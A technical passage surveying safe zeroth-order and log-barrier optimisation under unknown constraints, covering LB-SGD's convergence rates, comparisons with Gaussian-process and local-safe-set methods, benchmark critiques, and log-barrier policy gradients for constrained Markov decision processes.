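For non-convex problems, the rate follows from how much each step lowers the barrier. Let Δ be the error in the estimated gradient g. With the second cap in place, a step lowers the barrier by at least

γ‖g‖(½‖g‖ − ‖Δ‖).

LB-SGD stops when the measured gradient is no longer than 3η/4. Until then ‖g‖ exceeds 3η/4, and the batches are large enough to keep ‖Δ‖ below η/4, so the bracket is at least η/8. The step size is at least Cη. Multiplying the three factors gives a decrease of at least 3Cη³/32 per step. The barrier can only fall from its initial value to its minimum, so the number of steps is at most

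T = 11(B_η(x_0) − min B_η)/(Cη³).

When the search stops, the true gradient has norm at most 3η/4 + η/4 = η, so the final point is an η-KKT point. Each step takes on the order of η⁻⁴ measurements, as explained in the previous section. With ε = η, the search takes ε⁻³ steps of ε⁻⁴ measurements each, or ε⁻⁷ measurements in total, so halving ε multiplies this bound by 128.

The bound on T can be extremely loose even with one constraint. In the one-variable example with η = 0.1, where l and L are both 1, the bound is about 35 million steps, but with exact measurements the search meets the stopping criterion after 17. Most of the gap comes from C, which is calculated as if the margin could stay at its floor throughout the run, while in this example it never falls below η.

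If the functions are convex, the search needs fewer steps because the proof can measure progress by the distance to the barrier minimum x_η. With an exact gradient, each step satisfies

2γ_t(B_η(x_{t+1}) − B_η(x_η)) ≤ ‖x_t − x_η‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − x_η‖².

Adding these inequalities over all steps cancels every distance except the first and the last. The average gap in the barrier's value, weighted by step size, is therefore at most the initial squared distance divided by 2TCη. About η⁻² steps reduce it to η, and batches of order η⁻⁴ keep the error from noise equally small. The total number of measurements is of order ε⁻⁶, up to logarithmic factors. In the convex case, LB-SGD returns the weighted average of the points it visited. This average may never have been tested, but it is feasible if the visited points are, because convex constraints have a convex feasible set.

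The rate improves again when the barrier is strongly convex with constant μ, because the gap is then at most ‖∇B_η‖²/(2μ). Each step multiplies the gap by about 1 − μCη/2, so the method needs on the order of 1/(με) steps, up to logarithms. Because the bound uses the squared gradient, reaching a gap of η requires a gradient accuracy of only about √(μη) instead of η. This reduces the batch size from η⁻⁴ to η⁻³, and the total number of samples is on the order of ε⁻⁴.

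| Problem | Steps | Measurements per step | Total with first-order feedback | Total with zeroth-order feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁷ | d²ε⁻⁷ |
| Convex | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | d²ε⁻⁶ |
| Strongly convex | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | d²ε⁻⁴ |

The table omits constants and logarithms. The accuracy ε refers to the KKT conditions in the first row and to the objective's value in the other two. The factor d² comes from sensor noise in gradients estimated from function values. Going from 10 to 100 adjustable settings therefore multiplies the bound by 100. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in m.

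### Restarts with a decreasing η

In the preprint, Usmanova and colleagues used restarts to obtain a rate of ε⁻⁵ for strongly convex problems. As in the classical barrier method, each round starts where the last one ended, with η multiplied by a fixed factor ω below 1. Strong convexity guarantees that this starting point is close to the next barrier minimum, at a squared distance of order η/μ up to logarithmic factors. Each round therefore takes about 1/(μη) steps instead of 1/η². The early rounds need few measurements because they use small batches. With ω = 0.5, each round takes about 32 times as many measurements as the one before, so all the earlier rounds together take only about 3 per cent as many as the last.

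The journal version achieves ε⁻⁴ with a constant η and no restarts. Usmanova and colleagues credit Tingting Ni with helping to improve the bound. They still use a decreasing η in their experiments, where it works better, and reduce it by 15 or 30 per cent every three to seven steps. Neither version proves a rate for rounds this short.

The journal paper's summary table still lists ε⁻² steps for the strongly convex case, although the theorem gives ε⁻¹. It also lists a total proportional to 1/μ, but the conditions in the theorem's proof imply 1/μ², since the number of steps and the batch size both grow as 1/μ. For μ = 0.01, the resulting bound is a hundred times larger than the table's.

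### Earlier bounds for log barriers

Hinder and Ye's method takes ε⁻³ steps with exact gradients, so LB-SGD matches its dependence on ε for non-convex problems, and the additional factor of ε⁻⁴ comes entirely from noise. s0-LBM, the first extension to noisy function values, had a bound of d³/η⁷ that applied only to a single smooth constraint. LB-SGD removes a factor of d and allows any number of constraints, but adds the exponential constant to the bound.

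The LB-SGD paper quotes ZeLoBa's bound as d³/ε⁹, but Usmanova and colleagues state it as d²/η⁹ in the December 2019 version of the ZeLoBa paper. Either way, LB-SGD's exponent is 7 instead of 9, which is a factor of 10,000 at ε = 0.01. However, ZeLoBa also handles constraints with kinks, so the two bounds are not directly comparable. For such problems, its guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the problem and bounds the average length of the gradient, whereas LB-SGD's guarantee holds with high probability for a single run.

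### The price of not knowing the constraints

If the constraints are known, a method can take any step and then project the result, moving it to the nearest feasible point before measuring anything. The method never has to estimate a margin. Usmanova and colleagues compare LB-SGD with several such methods. For smooth convex problems with noisy function values, they cite a bound of d²/ε³ from Bach and Perchet (2016), who also prove d²/(με²) in the strongly convex case. For non-convex problems, they cite d/ε⁴ from Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018), who assume two-point feedback.

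| Problem | Known constraints | LB-SGD, unknown constraints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | d²ε⁻³ | d²ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻³ |
| Strongly convex, μ fixed | d²ε⁻² | d²ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² |
| Non-convex | dε⁻⁴ (two-point feedback) | d²ε⁻⁷ | dε⁻³ |

At ε = 0.1, the ratio for convex problems is 1,000, and at ε = 0.01 it is a million. Usmanova and colleagues call this ratio the "price of safety" and put it at ε⁻³ for strongly convex problems too. That figure matches the preprint's rate of ε⁻⁵, but under the improved theorem the ratio is ε⁻². Part of the ratio in the non-convex row is unrelated to safety, because two-point feedback greatly reduces the number of measurements needed to estimate a gradient.

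All these ratios compare upper bounds. LB-SGD's proof establishes how many measurements are enough for it, but not how many a safe method needs. That would require a lower bound, a proof that no method can do better on every problem of a given kind. The paper cites two lower bounds, both for easier problems. Shamir (2013) proved that convex optimisation from noisy function values takes on the order of d²/ε² measurements in the worst case, even if the constraints are known. For non-convex problems without constraints, Arjevani and colleagues (2019) proved that any method using noisy gradients needs at least ε⁻⁴ of them in the worst case, provided the dimension may grow as ε shrinks.

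Usmanova and colleagues compare the second bound with their own ε⁻⁷ and attribute the extra ε⁻³ to safety. This comparison doesn't show whether another safe method could narrow the gap. As of March 2024, they knew of no lower bound for safe convex optimisation with unknown constraints, so any part of the gap, from none to all of it, could have been unavoidable.

A rough count suggests that certifying safety need not account for most of the measurements. If the solution lies on a constraint boundary, a point within ε of the best objective value typically has a margin of order ε. Confirming that this margin is positive takes about σ²/ε² measurements, which is no more in terms of ε than Shamir's bound already requires. LB-SGD uses on the order of ε⁻⁴ measurements per step on convex problems because dividing by a small margin magnifies errors in the step direction, and a different way of choosing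 directions might avoid this. The count is not a proof because it leaves out the points on the way to the solution, which a safe method must also certify, and finding how many of these it needs would take further analysis.

Results for linear constraints with unknown coefficients support the same conclusion. Usmanova and colleagues list two safe methods, with bounds of d³/ε³ and d²/ε⁴ for convex objectives. Both methods receive noisy gradients of the objective but only noisy values of the constraints. Their lower exponents show that not knowing the constraints does not by itself make ε⁻⁶ unavoidable. But linearity helps greatly, because measurements at a few well-chosen points determine a linear constraint everywhere, up to noise. The method can therefore model the whole feasible set and plan its steps inside it. A general smooth constraint can bend anywhere the search has not yet been, so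 LB-SGD has to measure the constraint's margin and slope again at every step.

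## Log barriers compared with other methods of safe search

LB-SGD makes almost no use of its earlier measurements, even those taken close to the current point. Safe Bayesian optimisation instead fits models of the objective and each constraint to all the measurements so far. Other methods build a small safe region around the current point and optimise inside it. A recent method from control theory steers the constraint values directly, but it does not keep every trial feasible.

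### A statistical model of every function

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, models the objective and each constraint as a Gaussian process (GP). A GP treats the values of an unknown function at any set of points as jointly normal random variables. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the values at x and x′ before any measurement. Usual kernels make it high for nearby points and low for distant ones. Kimiaei and Kungurtsev (2025), in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers*, give the prediction that follows from measured values y at points X. With a prior mean of zero, it is

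μ(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x),

where K holds the covariances between the measured points and σ is the noise level. μ(x) is the best guess of the value at x, and s(x) is its standard deviation.

At each step, SafeOpt treats a point as safe if the upper confidence bound μ + bs of every constraint is at most zero there. The original version also uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the safe set. SafeOpt then selects the safe points that could still be the minimum or where a measurement could enlarge the safe set. It measures the one with the widest confidence interval and updates the model.

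In the feed-rate example, the single error-free reading is 20 °C below the limit at 12 mm/min. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 20 °C, b is 2, and the correlation between two feed rates a distance r apart is ρ = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), with a length scale ℓ of 5 mm/min. The prediction is then −20ρ and its standard deviation is 20√(1 − ρ²). The upper bound stays below zero as long as ρ is at least 0.894, so the safe range extends 2.4 mm/min to either side. A length scale of 10 mm/min doubles this to 4.7 mm/min. The length scale therefore determines how far the safe range extends, as the Lipschitz constant does, and the user has to justify it in the same way.

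With high probability, every trial is feasible if each function has a bounded norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures how strongly a function varies on the kernel's scale, and the user needs a bound on it to choose b. In return, SafeOpt finds the global optimum of the region it can reach safely from the start, whereas LB-SGD stops at the first local optimum. SafeOpt cannot cross to a separate feasible region, but in the earlier ellipse example it would in principle find the better of the two solutions from either side.

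Usmanova and colleagues quote a bound of γ(d)/ε² measurements for SafeOpt. At ε = 0.01, the factor ε⁻² is 10⁴, compared with 10¹⁴ for LB-SGD's ε⁻⁷. Although ε refers to the objective for SafeOpt and to the KKT conditions for LB-SGD, the GP bound is far better for one or two settings. However, γ(d) depends on the kernel and can grow exponentially with d. A GP provides little information about points more than about a length scale from any measurement, so covering a box ten length scales wide takes on the order of 100 measurements in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty.

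Exact GP updates take time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. Choosing the next trial means solving a non-convex problem over the whole safe set, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with d. SafeOptSwarm, a later variant, solves this problem heuristically, which makes a few more dimensions manageable.

### Why LineBO stalls at a boundary

LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the high-dimensional model search by working on one line at a time, so each subproblem has one variable whatever d is. It picks a direction, which may be random, a coordinate axis or an estimated gradient direction. It then runs SafeOpt along the line through the current point in that direction, moves to the best point it finds and repeats. SafeOpt's safety guarantee carries over, but Kirschner and colleagues prove convergence only for problems without constraints.

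Usmanova and colleagues explain how searching along random lines can go wrong when the solution lies on the boundary. At a boundary point, a useful direction must lower the objective and lead into the feasible set. Let φ be the angle between the direction of steepest descent, −∇f_0, and the direction that leads straight out of the feasible set, ∇f_1. The useful directions form a wedge of angle φ. A line can be followed in two directions, so a random line is useful with probability φ/180°. This probability is one in nine when φ = 20° and one in ninety when φ = 2°. At the solution, the two vectors point the same way and φ is zero.

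They add that suitable directions are harder to find in higher dimensions. With a single smooth constraint, however, the probability is φ/180° in every dimension, because only the direction's component in the plane of the two gradients matters. The gain from each useful line shrinks with d, but it does so without constraints as well. The probability falls if the point touches several constraint boundaries at once. With ten mutually perpendicular boundaries, only one random line in 512 leads into the feasible set.

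A barrier search is less prone to this problem because its constraint terms turn the step parallel to the limit while some margin remains. It therefore does not need to find a narrow wedge by chance.

### The LB-SGD benchmarks

In work published between 2022 and 2024, Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and LineBO on three test problems, averaging each result over ten runs. The first problem minimises ‖x − x_0‖²/(4d), where every coordinate of x_0 is 2, inside a box with |x_i| ≤ 1/√d. Its solution is a corner of the box, and the noise level is 0.001. SafeOpt used a Gaussian kernel here because a linear kernel would have given it prior knowledge that the constraints are linear. The second problem minimises the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley, inside two overlapping balls. The first two problems have two to four variables. The third minimises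 the negative Gaussian −exp(−4‖x‖²) inside an ellipsoid with 2, 10 or 20 variables, and compares LB-SGD only with LineBO.

| Problem | d | SafeOpt (seconds) | LineBO (seconds) | LB-SGD (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 114.4 | 17.8 | 0.9 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 212.5 | 40.8 | 0.8 |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 27.0 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Rosenbrock | 3 | 44.9 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
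| Rosenbrock | 4 | 63.0 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| Negative Gaussian | 2 | – | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| Negative Gaussian | 10 | – | 298.1 | 2.2 |
| Negative Gaussian | 20 | – | 1,038.5 | 2.7 |

For d = 3 and 4, the SafeOpt column refers to SafeOptSwarm. The quadratic problem is hard for GP methods partly because it has 2d constraints, each with its own model, while the Rosenbrock problem has two constraints regardless of d.

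These times were measured on a laptop and cover a whole run. They matter when trials are quick, as in a simulator. If each trial means grinding an insert for a minute or more, 1,038 seconds of computing adds only 17 minutes to the search, and the number of trials matters much more. LB-SGD has a modest lead in number of trials on the small problems. It beat both SafeOpt and LineBO on the quadratic problem only at d = 4. On the Rosenbrock problem at d = 4, it did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO.

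The Rosenbrock problem is also easier than its name suggests. Feasible points must lie within 0.1 of the origin and within 0.2 of the point whose coordinates all equal −0.05. For up to four variables, the first condition implies the second, so only one constraint restricts the search. The Rosenbrock function's curved valley is almost straight within 0.1 of the origin.

The third problem gives the clearest evidence. With an ellipsoid of size r = 0.5, the solution lay on the boundary and LineBO performed poorly, as expected from the argument about narrow wedges. When Usmanova and colleagues raised r to 10, the solution moved into the interior and LineBO worked efficiently again. The objective was the same in both cases, so the difficulty comes from the boundary, not from the 20 variables.

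### One measurement where the theorem asks for millions

In these runs LB-SGD took about d/2 measurements per step on the quadratic problem, d − 1 on the Rosenbrock problem and about (d + 1)/2 on the negative Gaussian. These batches are very small, with one to three measurements per step in the small problems and about ten for d = 20.

In the experiment on the quadratic problem with d = 2, each step used one probe, far fewer than the convergence theorem requires. The problem has four constraints, a feasible set of diameter 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. For η = 0.01, the barrier minimum is about 0.03 from the nearest limits. With 100 steps and δ̂ = 0.05, the theorem for convex problems requires an error of at most about 0.00001 in each measured margin near that point. At a noise level of 0.001, this takes 10,000 measurements per step. The condition on the gradients is stricter. It takes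 millions of probes per step even with a perfect sensor, because random directions capture only part of a gradient.

With so few probes, a single gradient estimate is poor. For a linear function and noiseless measurements, the typical error is √((d − 1)/n) times the gradient's length, or about 1.4 for d = 20 and n = 10. The search makes progress only because these errors tend to cancel over many steps. The convergence proof does not use this cancellation, since it requires an accurate direction at every step. The benchmarks therefore show that LB-SGD can converge under conditions the theorem does not cover, but they do not test the theorem.

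The safety theorem allows batches of any size if the confidence bounds are valid. In the quadratic example, the margins were easy to certify because a single reading determines the margin to within about 0.003, a tenth of the distance to the limit. The slopes were harder to certify because a valid bound on a slope estimated from one random direction would be wider than the range that the Lipschitz constant L already allows, so the user would do better to use L.

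Ten runs are also too few to show that the probability of failure is small. The published curves average the constraint values over the runs, so they can stay below zero even if one run violates the constraint. If all ten runs were feasible, the failure probability could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it is at most 5 per cent, an experimenter would need 59 runs without a violation. Usmanova and colleagues list sensitivity to noise as a weakness of LB-SGD, along with several parameters the user must set, such as the initial η and the rate at which it decreases.

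### Optimising inside a local safe set

LB-SGD applies the quadratic upper bound along one line, in the direction of its barrier step. SZO-QQ, which Guo and colleagues published in 2022, applies a similar bound in all directions at once. At the current point x_k it estimates the gradient G_i of each constraint by moving one coordinate at a time. It then certifies every x that satisfies

f_i(x_k) + ⟨G_i, x − x_k⟩ + 2M_i‖x − x_k‖² ≤ 0

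for all i. The factor 2M_i, instead of the usual M_i/2, leaves room for the error in G_i. For each constraint, the certified region is a ball whose centre lies further from the limit than x_k does, and the local safe set is the intersection of these balls. The next point is the one in this set that minimises f_0(x) + μ‖x − x_k‖², where a small μ discourages long moves. If f_0 is unknown, the user can minimise a new variable t instead and add the constraint f_0(x) ≤ t.

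Every step thus requires solving a convex problem with m quadratic constraints, for which standard solvers exist. The method assumes a safe start, known L and M, and exact measurements. Under these assumptions, every point x_k is feasible and the objective never increases. If the problem is also convex and no constraint has a zero gradient where it limits the solution, the objective converges to the global minimum.

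The probes in the 2022 paper can be unsafe. The method moves each coordinate by up to 2α/(L√d), where α is the smallest margin. The Lipschitz constant guarantees feasibility only up to a distance of α/L, so with fewer than four variables a probe can land outside the feasible region. In the paper's own example, x = 1.49 and the limit is 1.5, but the formula puts the probe at 1.503. A follow-up paper limits the radius to α/(L√d), which is safe in any dimension.

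Guo and colleagues also tested SZO-QQ on a non-convex control problem. The task was to choose six two-dimensional inputs for a system with an unmodelled disturbance, starting from a feasible sequence with a cost of 6.81. A plan that ignored the disturbance had a predicted cost of 5.78 but broke the state limits. SZO-QQ reached 5.96 in 57 seconds, the same cost that a conventional solver found when given the disturbance. Stopping earlier gave 6.00 in 12 seconds. The paper's bound on the number of steps for the longer run is about 850 billion, which is as loose in practice as the bounds for LB-SGD.

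The follow-up method, SZO-LP, keeps the search away from the boundary on purpose. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs*, choose the direction s of each step by solving

minimise ⟨G_0, s⟩ subject to ⟨G_i, s⟩ ≤ −2ε for every constraint with margin at most 2ε,

where the absolute values of the components of s may add up to at most 1. This linear program looks for a direction that lowers the objective and also increases all the small margins. The extended MFCQ assumes that a direction of the second kind exists near the boundary, and SZO-LP computes one explicitly. If the predicted decrease is less than 2ε, the method halves ε, which lets the search come closer to the limits.

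In the earlier two-variable example (minimise −x_1 − x_2 subject to x_1 ≤ 10 and x_2 ≤ 1), only the second constraint has a small margin at the point (5, 0.99) with ε = 0.05. The linear program returns s = (0.9, −0.1), which runs along that constraint's boundary and slightly away from it. SZO-LP then compares two step lengths. The first is the longest that stays inside the local safe set (0.114 here, if the user assumes M = 1), and the second is the fixed length ε/(4(L + M)) (0.006 here), for which the proof guarantees a decrease in the objective. SZO-LP takes whichever gives the lower objective, but after a preset number of steps it uses only the fixed length.

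SZO-LP does not need convexity. At least one accumulation point of its iterates is a KKT point, provided the gradients of the constraints active there are linearly independent. Like LB-SGD, it can therefore end at a local optimum. Guo and colleagues prove no convergence rate, so there is no bound to compare with LB-SGD's ε⁻⁷.

### Comparisons on exact measurements

The 2022 paper compares SZO-QQ with s0-LBM, the predecessor of LB-SGD, on a convex problem with two variables, three constraints and a solution on the boundary. No method violated a constraint. s0-LBM led for the first 1.5 seconds because each of its steps takes little computation, but SZO-QQ overtook it when it slowed down near the boundary. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the Lipschitz rule, so their criticism does not carry over directly to LB-SGD. SafeOptSwarm was slow because it spent many trials near the boundary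 far from the solution to enlarge its safe set.

In their 2023 comparison, Guo and colleagues tested LB-SGD alongside SZO-LP, SZO-QQ and extremum seeking, which estimates the slope of a barrier function by adding small oscillations to the variables. The task was to find the lowest-cost generator settings for a simulated 30-node power network, with 11 variables and 158 limits on voltages, currents and power. All four methods stayed within the limits and ended close to 800.14, the cost a solver found using the true model.

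SZO-LP lowered the cost fastest, per second and per measurement. Its linear programs never contained more than two constraints, because few margins were small at once. It solved the first 60 in 5.6 seconds, while SZO-QQ needed 72 seconds for 60 problems that each included every constraint. SZO-QQ also came too close to the boundary too early. When its smallest margin first fell below 0.005, the cost was still 805.27, compared with 801.77 for SZO-LP at the same stage. LB-SGD reached a low cost quickly because it solves no subproblems, but it needed more steps than the two SZO methods, and therefore more measurements, since each method took the same number per step.

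LB-SGD came close to the optimum here in an ordinary run, even though the constant c in its convergence proof is about 10⁻⁵³⁸ with 158 constraints and l/L = 0.5. This supports the view that the exponential dependence on the number of constraints, m, comes from the proof rather than the method.

Both papers use exact simulated values and leave noisy measurements to future work, so LB-SGD gains nothing from the confidence bounds and averaging that distinguish it. The SZO methods would need substantial changes to handle noise. SZO-QQ limits its probe radius to 1/k in step k so that its gradient errors vanish. But with a noise level of 0.001, the error in each slope is at least 0.14 in step 100 and 1.4 in step 1,000, and the certified region is no longer reliable. On this evidence, SZO-LP is the stronger candidate for a precise simulator, but the comparison does not show which method is better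 for a noisy machine.

None of these tests is fully independent. Andreas Krause helped develop both SafeOpt and LB-SGD, and Maryam Kamgarpour co-authored LB-SGD and both SZO methods. Kimiaei and Kungurtsev include LB-SGD in their 2025 survey, but their own experiments use direct search and differential evolution, two older families of search methods, with machine learning added.

### Steering the constraint values

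In *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2025) treat optimisation as a control problem. They use feedback linearisation, a control technique that chooses an input to cancel a system's non-linear behaviour. Their method, ZOFL, moves from x_t to x_t − γ(G_0 + Σ λ_i G_i), as a primal-dual method does, but it calculates the multipliers λ_i from scratch at each step so that the constraint values follow a prescribed course.

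With one constraint, let a and b be the dot products of the gradient of f_1 with G_0 and G_1. To first order, a step changes f_1 by −γ(a + λb). Setting λ = (Kf_1 − a)/b, for a positive constant K, makes this change −γKf_1. With γ = 0.1 and K = 1, a violation of 0.5 shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below 0.01 after 38 steps. For an inequality constraint, ZOFL uses this λ only if it is positive.

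Both slopes must be those of the true constraint. If the method calculated a and b from its random estimate G_1 alone, the cancellation would fail and f_1 could drift. But the full gradient is unnecessary, because the directions G_0 and G_1 are known and two probes along each are enough to measure how f_1 changes there.

At a feasible point, the same formula lets a margin shrink by at most the fraction γK per step. This resembles the halving rule, with a tenth in place of a half. The halving rule also allows for the curvature of the constraint, whereas ZOFL ignores it, and a curved constraint can push the next point across the limit. For one constraint, Zhang and colleagues prove that after a feasible start the violation stays below

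(C_1γ + C_2r²)/K

with high probability, where r is the radius of the probes used for a and b. This is small if γ and r are small, but it is not zero. The method therefore does not offer safety during search as defined here, and nothing keeps the probes feasible either. A user could subtract the bound from the limit in advance, which would make the steps themselves feasible. The constants make this expensive. With 100 variables and all the problem's constants equal to 1, C_1 is about 650,000, and a bound of 0.01 requires a step size of about 0.000000015.

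ZOFL also assumes that the gradients of all the constraints, including those far from their limits, are linearly independent throughout the region it visits. This rules out problems with more constraints than variables, such as the power network problem or even one with only box constraints. In exchange, ZOFL can start from an infeasible point, which none of the other methods can safely do.

Each step takes little computation, since the method solves a system with one equation per constraint, but the theory requires many measurements. For one constraint, 100 variables, 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, it requires about 630 random directions per step, with two evaluations each. Probing the coordinates one by one would take only 100 pairs of evaluations and give a nearly exact gradient. The required number of random directions grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, so it falls below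 the number of coordinates at around 700 variables.

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate KKT point only for equality constraints. Their "global" convergence means convergence from any starting point, and the result may be a local optimum. Their experiments cover a quadratic problem with 100 variables and a heating controller with a comfort limit. ZOFL violated the constraints less than three other zeroth-order methods at a similar cost, but LB-SGD was not among them. The noise in their analysis comes from the random choice of directions, and they say they have not established how the method performs with very noisy measurements.

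### Combining a barrier with a Gaussian process

Usmanova and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining the global model of Bayesian optimisation with their barrier steps, which take little computation. Their safety proof already allows this, since it requires a lower bound on each margin and an upper bound on each slope, whether these come from averages of new measurements or from a model. A GP with a smooth kernel supplies both bounds because it also predicts derivatives and their uncertainty.

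A GP would mainly reduce the number of measurements needed. Near the solution, LB-SGD takes short steps and measures a full batch at each one. If 50 successive points lie well within one length scale, a GP can estimate the current margin from 200 measurements at each point nearly as well as from 10,000 at the current point. The GP can treat each batch average as a single data point with less noise, so it handles 50 points instead of 10,000, and the cubic growth in update time is not a problem.

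The drawback is that safety would then depend on the kernel as well as on M. A more cautious combination uses the GP only to choose the direction of the step and calculates the step length from LB-SGD's margins and slopes. Since the safety theorem holds for any direction, a badly chosen kernel could waste measurements but could not make the search cross a limit. The batches would still have to be large enough to certify each step, but they would not need the far greater number of measurements required for an accurate direction.

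## Log-barrier policy gradients in constrained Markov decision processes

In policy search, the setting x consists of the policy's parameters. Even a small neural network has thousands of them, far more than safe Bayesian optimisation can handle. But an episode run with the policy π_x gives noisy values and gradients of both the return and the costs, so the search needs no extra trials to estimate the gradients.

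Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to this problem. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while learning is feasible. Under further assumptions, the final policy is also close to the best policy overall, whereas LB-SGD in general is guaranteed only to reach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions.

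### Gradients without probes

Ni and Kamgarpour write every constraint as V_i(x) ≥ 0, so that its value is also its margin. For a limit d on the expected discounted cost, we can set r_i(s, a) = (1 − γ)d − c(s, a), where γ is the discount factor (unrelated to the step size γ_t). Then

V_i(x) = E[Σ γ^t r_i(s_t, a_t)] = d − J_c(π_x) = α_i(x).

V_0(x) is the expected discounted return, which the search maximises.

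The policy-gradient theorem gives the gradient of each V_i as an average over episodes:

∇V_i(x) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_i(s_t, a_t) Σ_{k≤t} ∇ log π_x(a_k | s_k)].

The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on x, so the unknown dynamics drop out of the derivative. The inner sum stops at step t because later actions cannot affect the reward at step t.

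This removes zeroth-order search's requirement that every probe around the current point also be feasible. Here the agent runs only the current policy, and one batch of n episodes supplies all the values and gradients. The bound on the gradient's random error is proportional to M_g/(√n (1 − γ)^{3/2}), where M_g is the maximum length of ∇ log π_x. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters.

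Episodes in this theory never end, so the method cuts them off after H steps. The missing part changes each value by at most γ^H/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and H = 100 this is 0.00027, and each further 22 steps reduce it about tenfold. Unlike random error, it does not shrink with more episodes, so the method subtracts it separately from the measured margin:

α̲_i = V̂_i − γ^H/(1 − γ) − √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)/(1 − γ),

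where V̂_i is the average over the batch.

### The barrier and a robot with two speeds

Since the problem is now one of maximisation, the signs change. The barrier objective and the update are

B_η(x) = V_0(x) + η Σ log V_i(x),

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_t [∇̂V_0(x_t) + η Σ ∇̂V_i(x_t)/V̂_i(x_t)],

where ∇̂ marks an estimated gradient. The step size γ_t respects both of LB-SGD's caps, the halving rule and the curvature limit, with the truncation errors included in the confidence bounds. The search stops when the estimated barrier gradient is no longer than η/2.

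Suppose a robot has one state and chooses between two actions at every step. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while driving slowly earns 0.5 and incurs no cost. With γ = 0.9 and a probability p of driving fast, the expected return is 5 + 5p and the expected cost is 10p. If the cost may not exceed 2, the best policy has p = 0.2 and a return of 6.

The barrier objective is 5 + 5p + η log(2 − 10p). Its derivative is zero where 5 = 10η/(2 − 10p), so the margin at the optimum is 2η.

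| η | Probability of driving fast | Expected cost | Margin | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.95 |

In both rows the return is exactly η below its best value, as the bound mη for convex problems allows. The problem is linear in p, but the search does not adjust p directly. A softmax policy has one parameter for each action in each state, and here

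p = e^{x_1}/(e^{x_1} + e^{x_2}).

As a function of x_1 and x_2, the return is neither convex nor concave.

### Constants that follow from the policy class

On a machine, the user has to vouch for the smoothness constant M. In a CMDP, M follows from the policy class, which the user chooses. Suppose that the first derivatives of log π_x never exceed M_g in length, that its second derivatives never exceed M_h, and that rewards and utilities lie between −1 and 1. Then every V_i has

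L = M_g/(1 − γ)² and M = (M_g² + M_h)/(1 − γ)².

The reward at step t depends on the t + 1 actions up to that step. Each action adds at most M_g to the slope of the expected reward and at most M_g² + M_h to its curvature. Weighting t + 1 by γ^t and summing over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ)². This argument doesn't depend on how the environment responds, so the user needs to know only the range of the costs.

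The assumption holds for softmax policies, for log-linear policies with bounded features, and for Gaussian policies whose actions are clipped. For softmax, Ni and Kamgarpour take M_g = M_h = 1. The gradient for a rarely chosen action can have a norm as large as √2, but its mean square stays below 1, which is enough for the formula for M. The assumption is harder to verify for a neural network, because the user has to bound the network's derivatives over all the parameters the search might reach. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest estimating M from sampled episodes instead. The estimate measures the curvature at the current policy but does not bound it along the next step, so the guarantee again depends on an unproven number.

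Even the proven constants can be very loose. For γ = 0.99 and M_g = M_h = 1, M is 20,000. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to human judgments and uses a sharper L of M_g/(1 − γ)^{3/2}. This lowers L from 10,000 to 1,000 in this example, but the step rule depends on M, whose order is unchanged.

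One update of the robot's policy shows what this costs. Start at p = 0.05 with η = 0.05 and exact measurements, so that the margin is 1.5. The gradients are ∇V_0 = 0.2375 (1, −1) and ∇V_1 = −0.475 (1, −1), and the barrier's gradient is

(0.2375 − 0.05 × 0.475/1.5) (1, −1) = 0.222 (1, −1).

With M = 200, the halving rule allows a step of length 0.080, but the curvature cap shortens it to 0.0012. The update raises p from 0.05 to 0.05008 and the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.5008. The true smoothness constant is about 1.9, and with that value the same update would raise p to 0.059, a change about a hundred times as large. The general formula must allow for actions that change all later states, which cannot happen when there is only one state.

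### What the feasibility theorem guarantees

Ni and Kamgarpour assume a known safe start and the extended MFCQ, whose minimum rate they call ℓ. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − mTδ, every margin stays above cη throughout the T updates, where

c = (ℓ(1 − γ)²/(4M_g(1 + 4m/3)))^m.

The proof generally follows the one for LB-SGD. Its count of mT possible failures omits some of the confidence bounds, as did the count in the LB-SGD preprint. Chen and colleagues instead count 2m + 1 estimates per update.

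The discount factor lowers the floor further. For the robot with η = 0.05, ℓ is about 2.2 and c is 0.0024, so the theorem guarantees a margin of only 0.00012, although the margin at the barrier optimum is 0.1. The batch size in the proof depends on this floor, and for δ = 0.00001 it is about 10²⁵ episodes per update, even though the robot has only one state and two actions. Certifying that a margin of 0.1 is positive takes only about 244,000 episodes.

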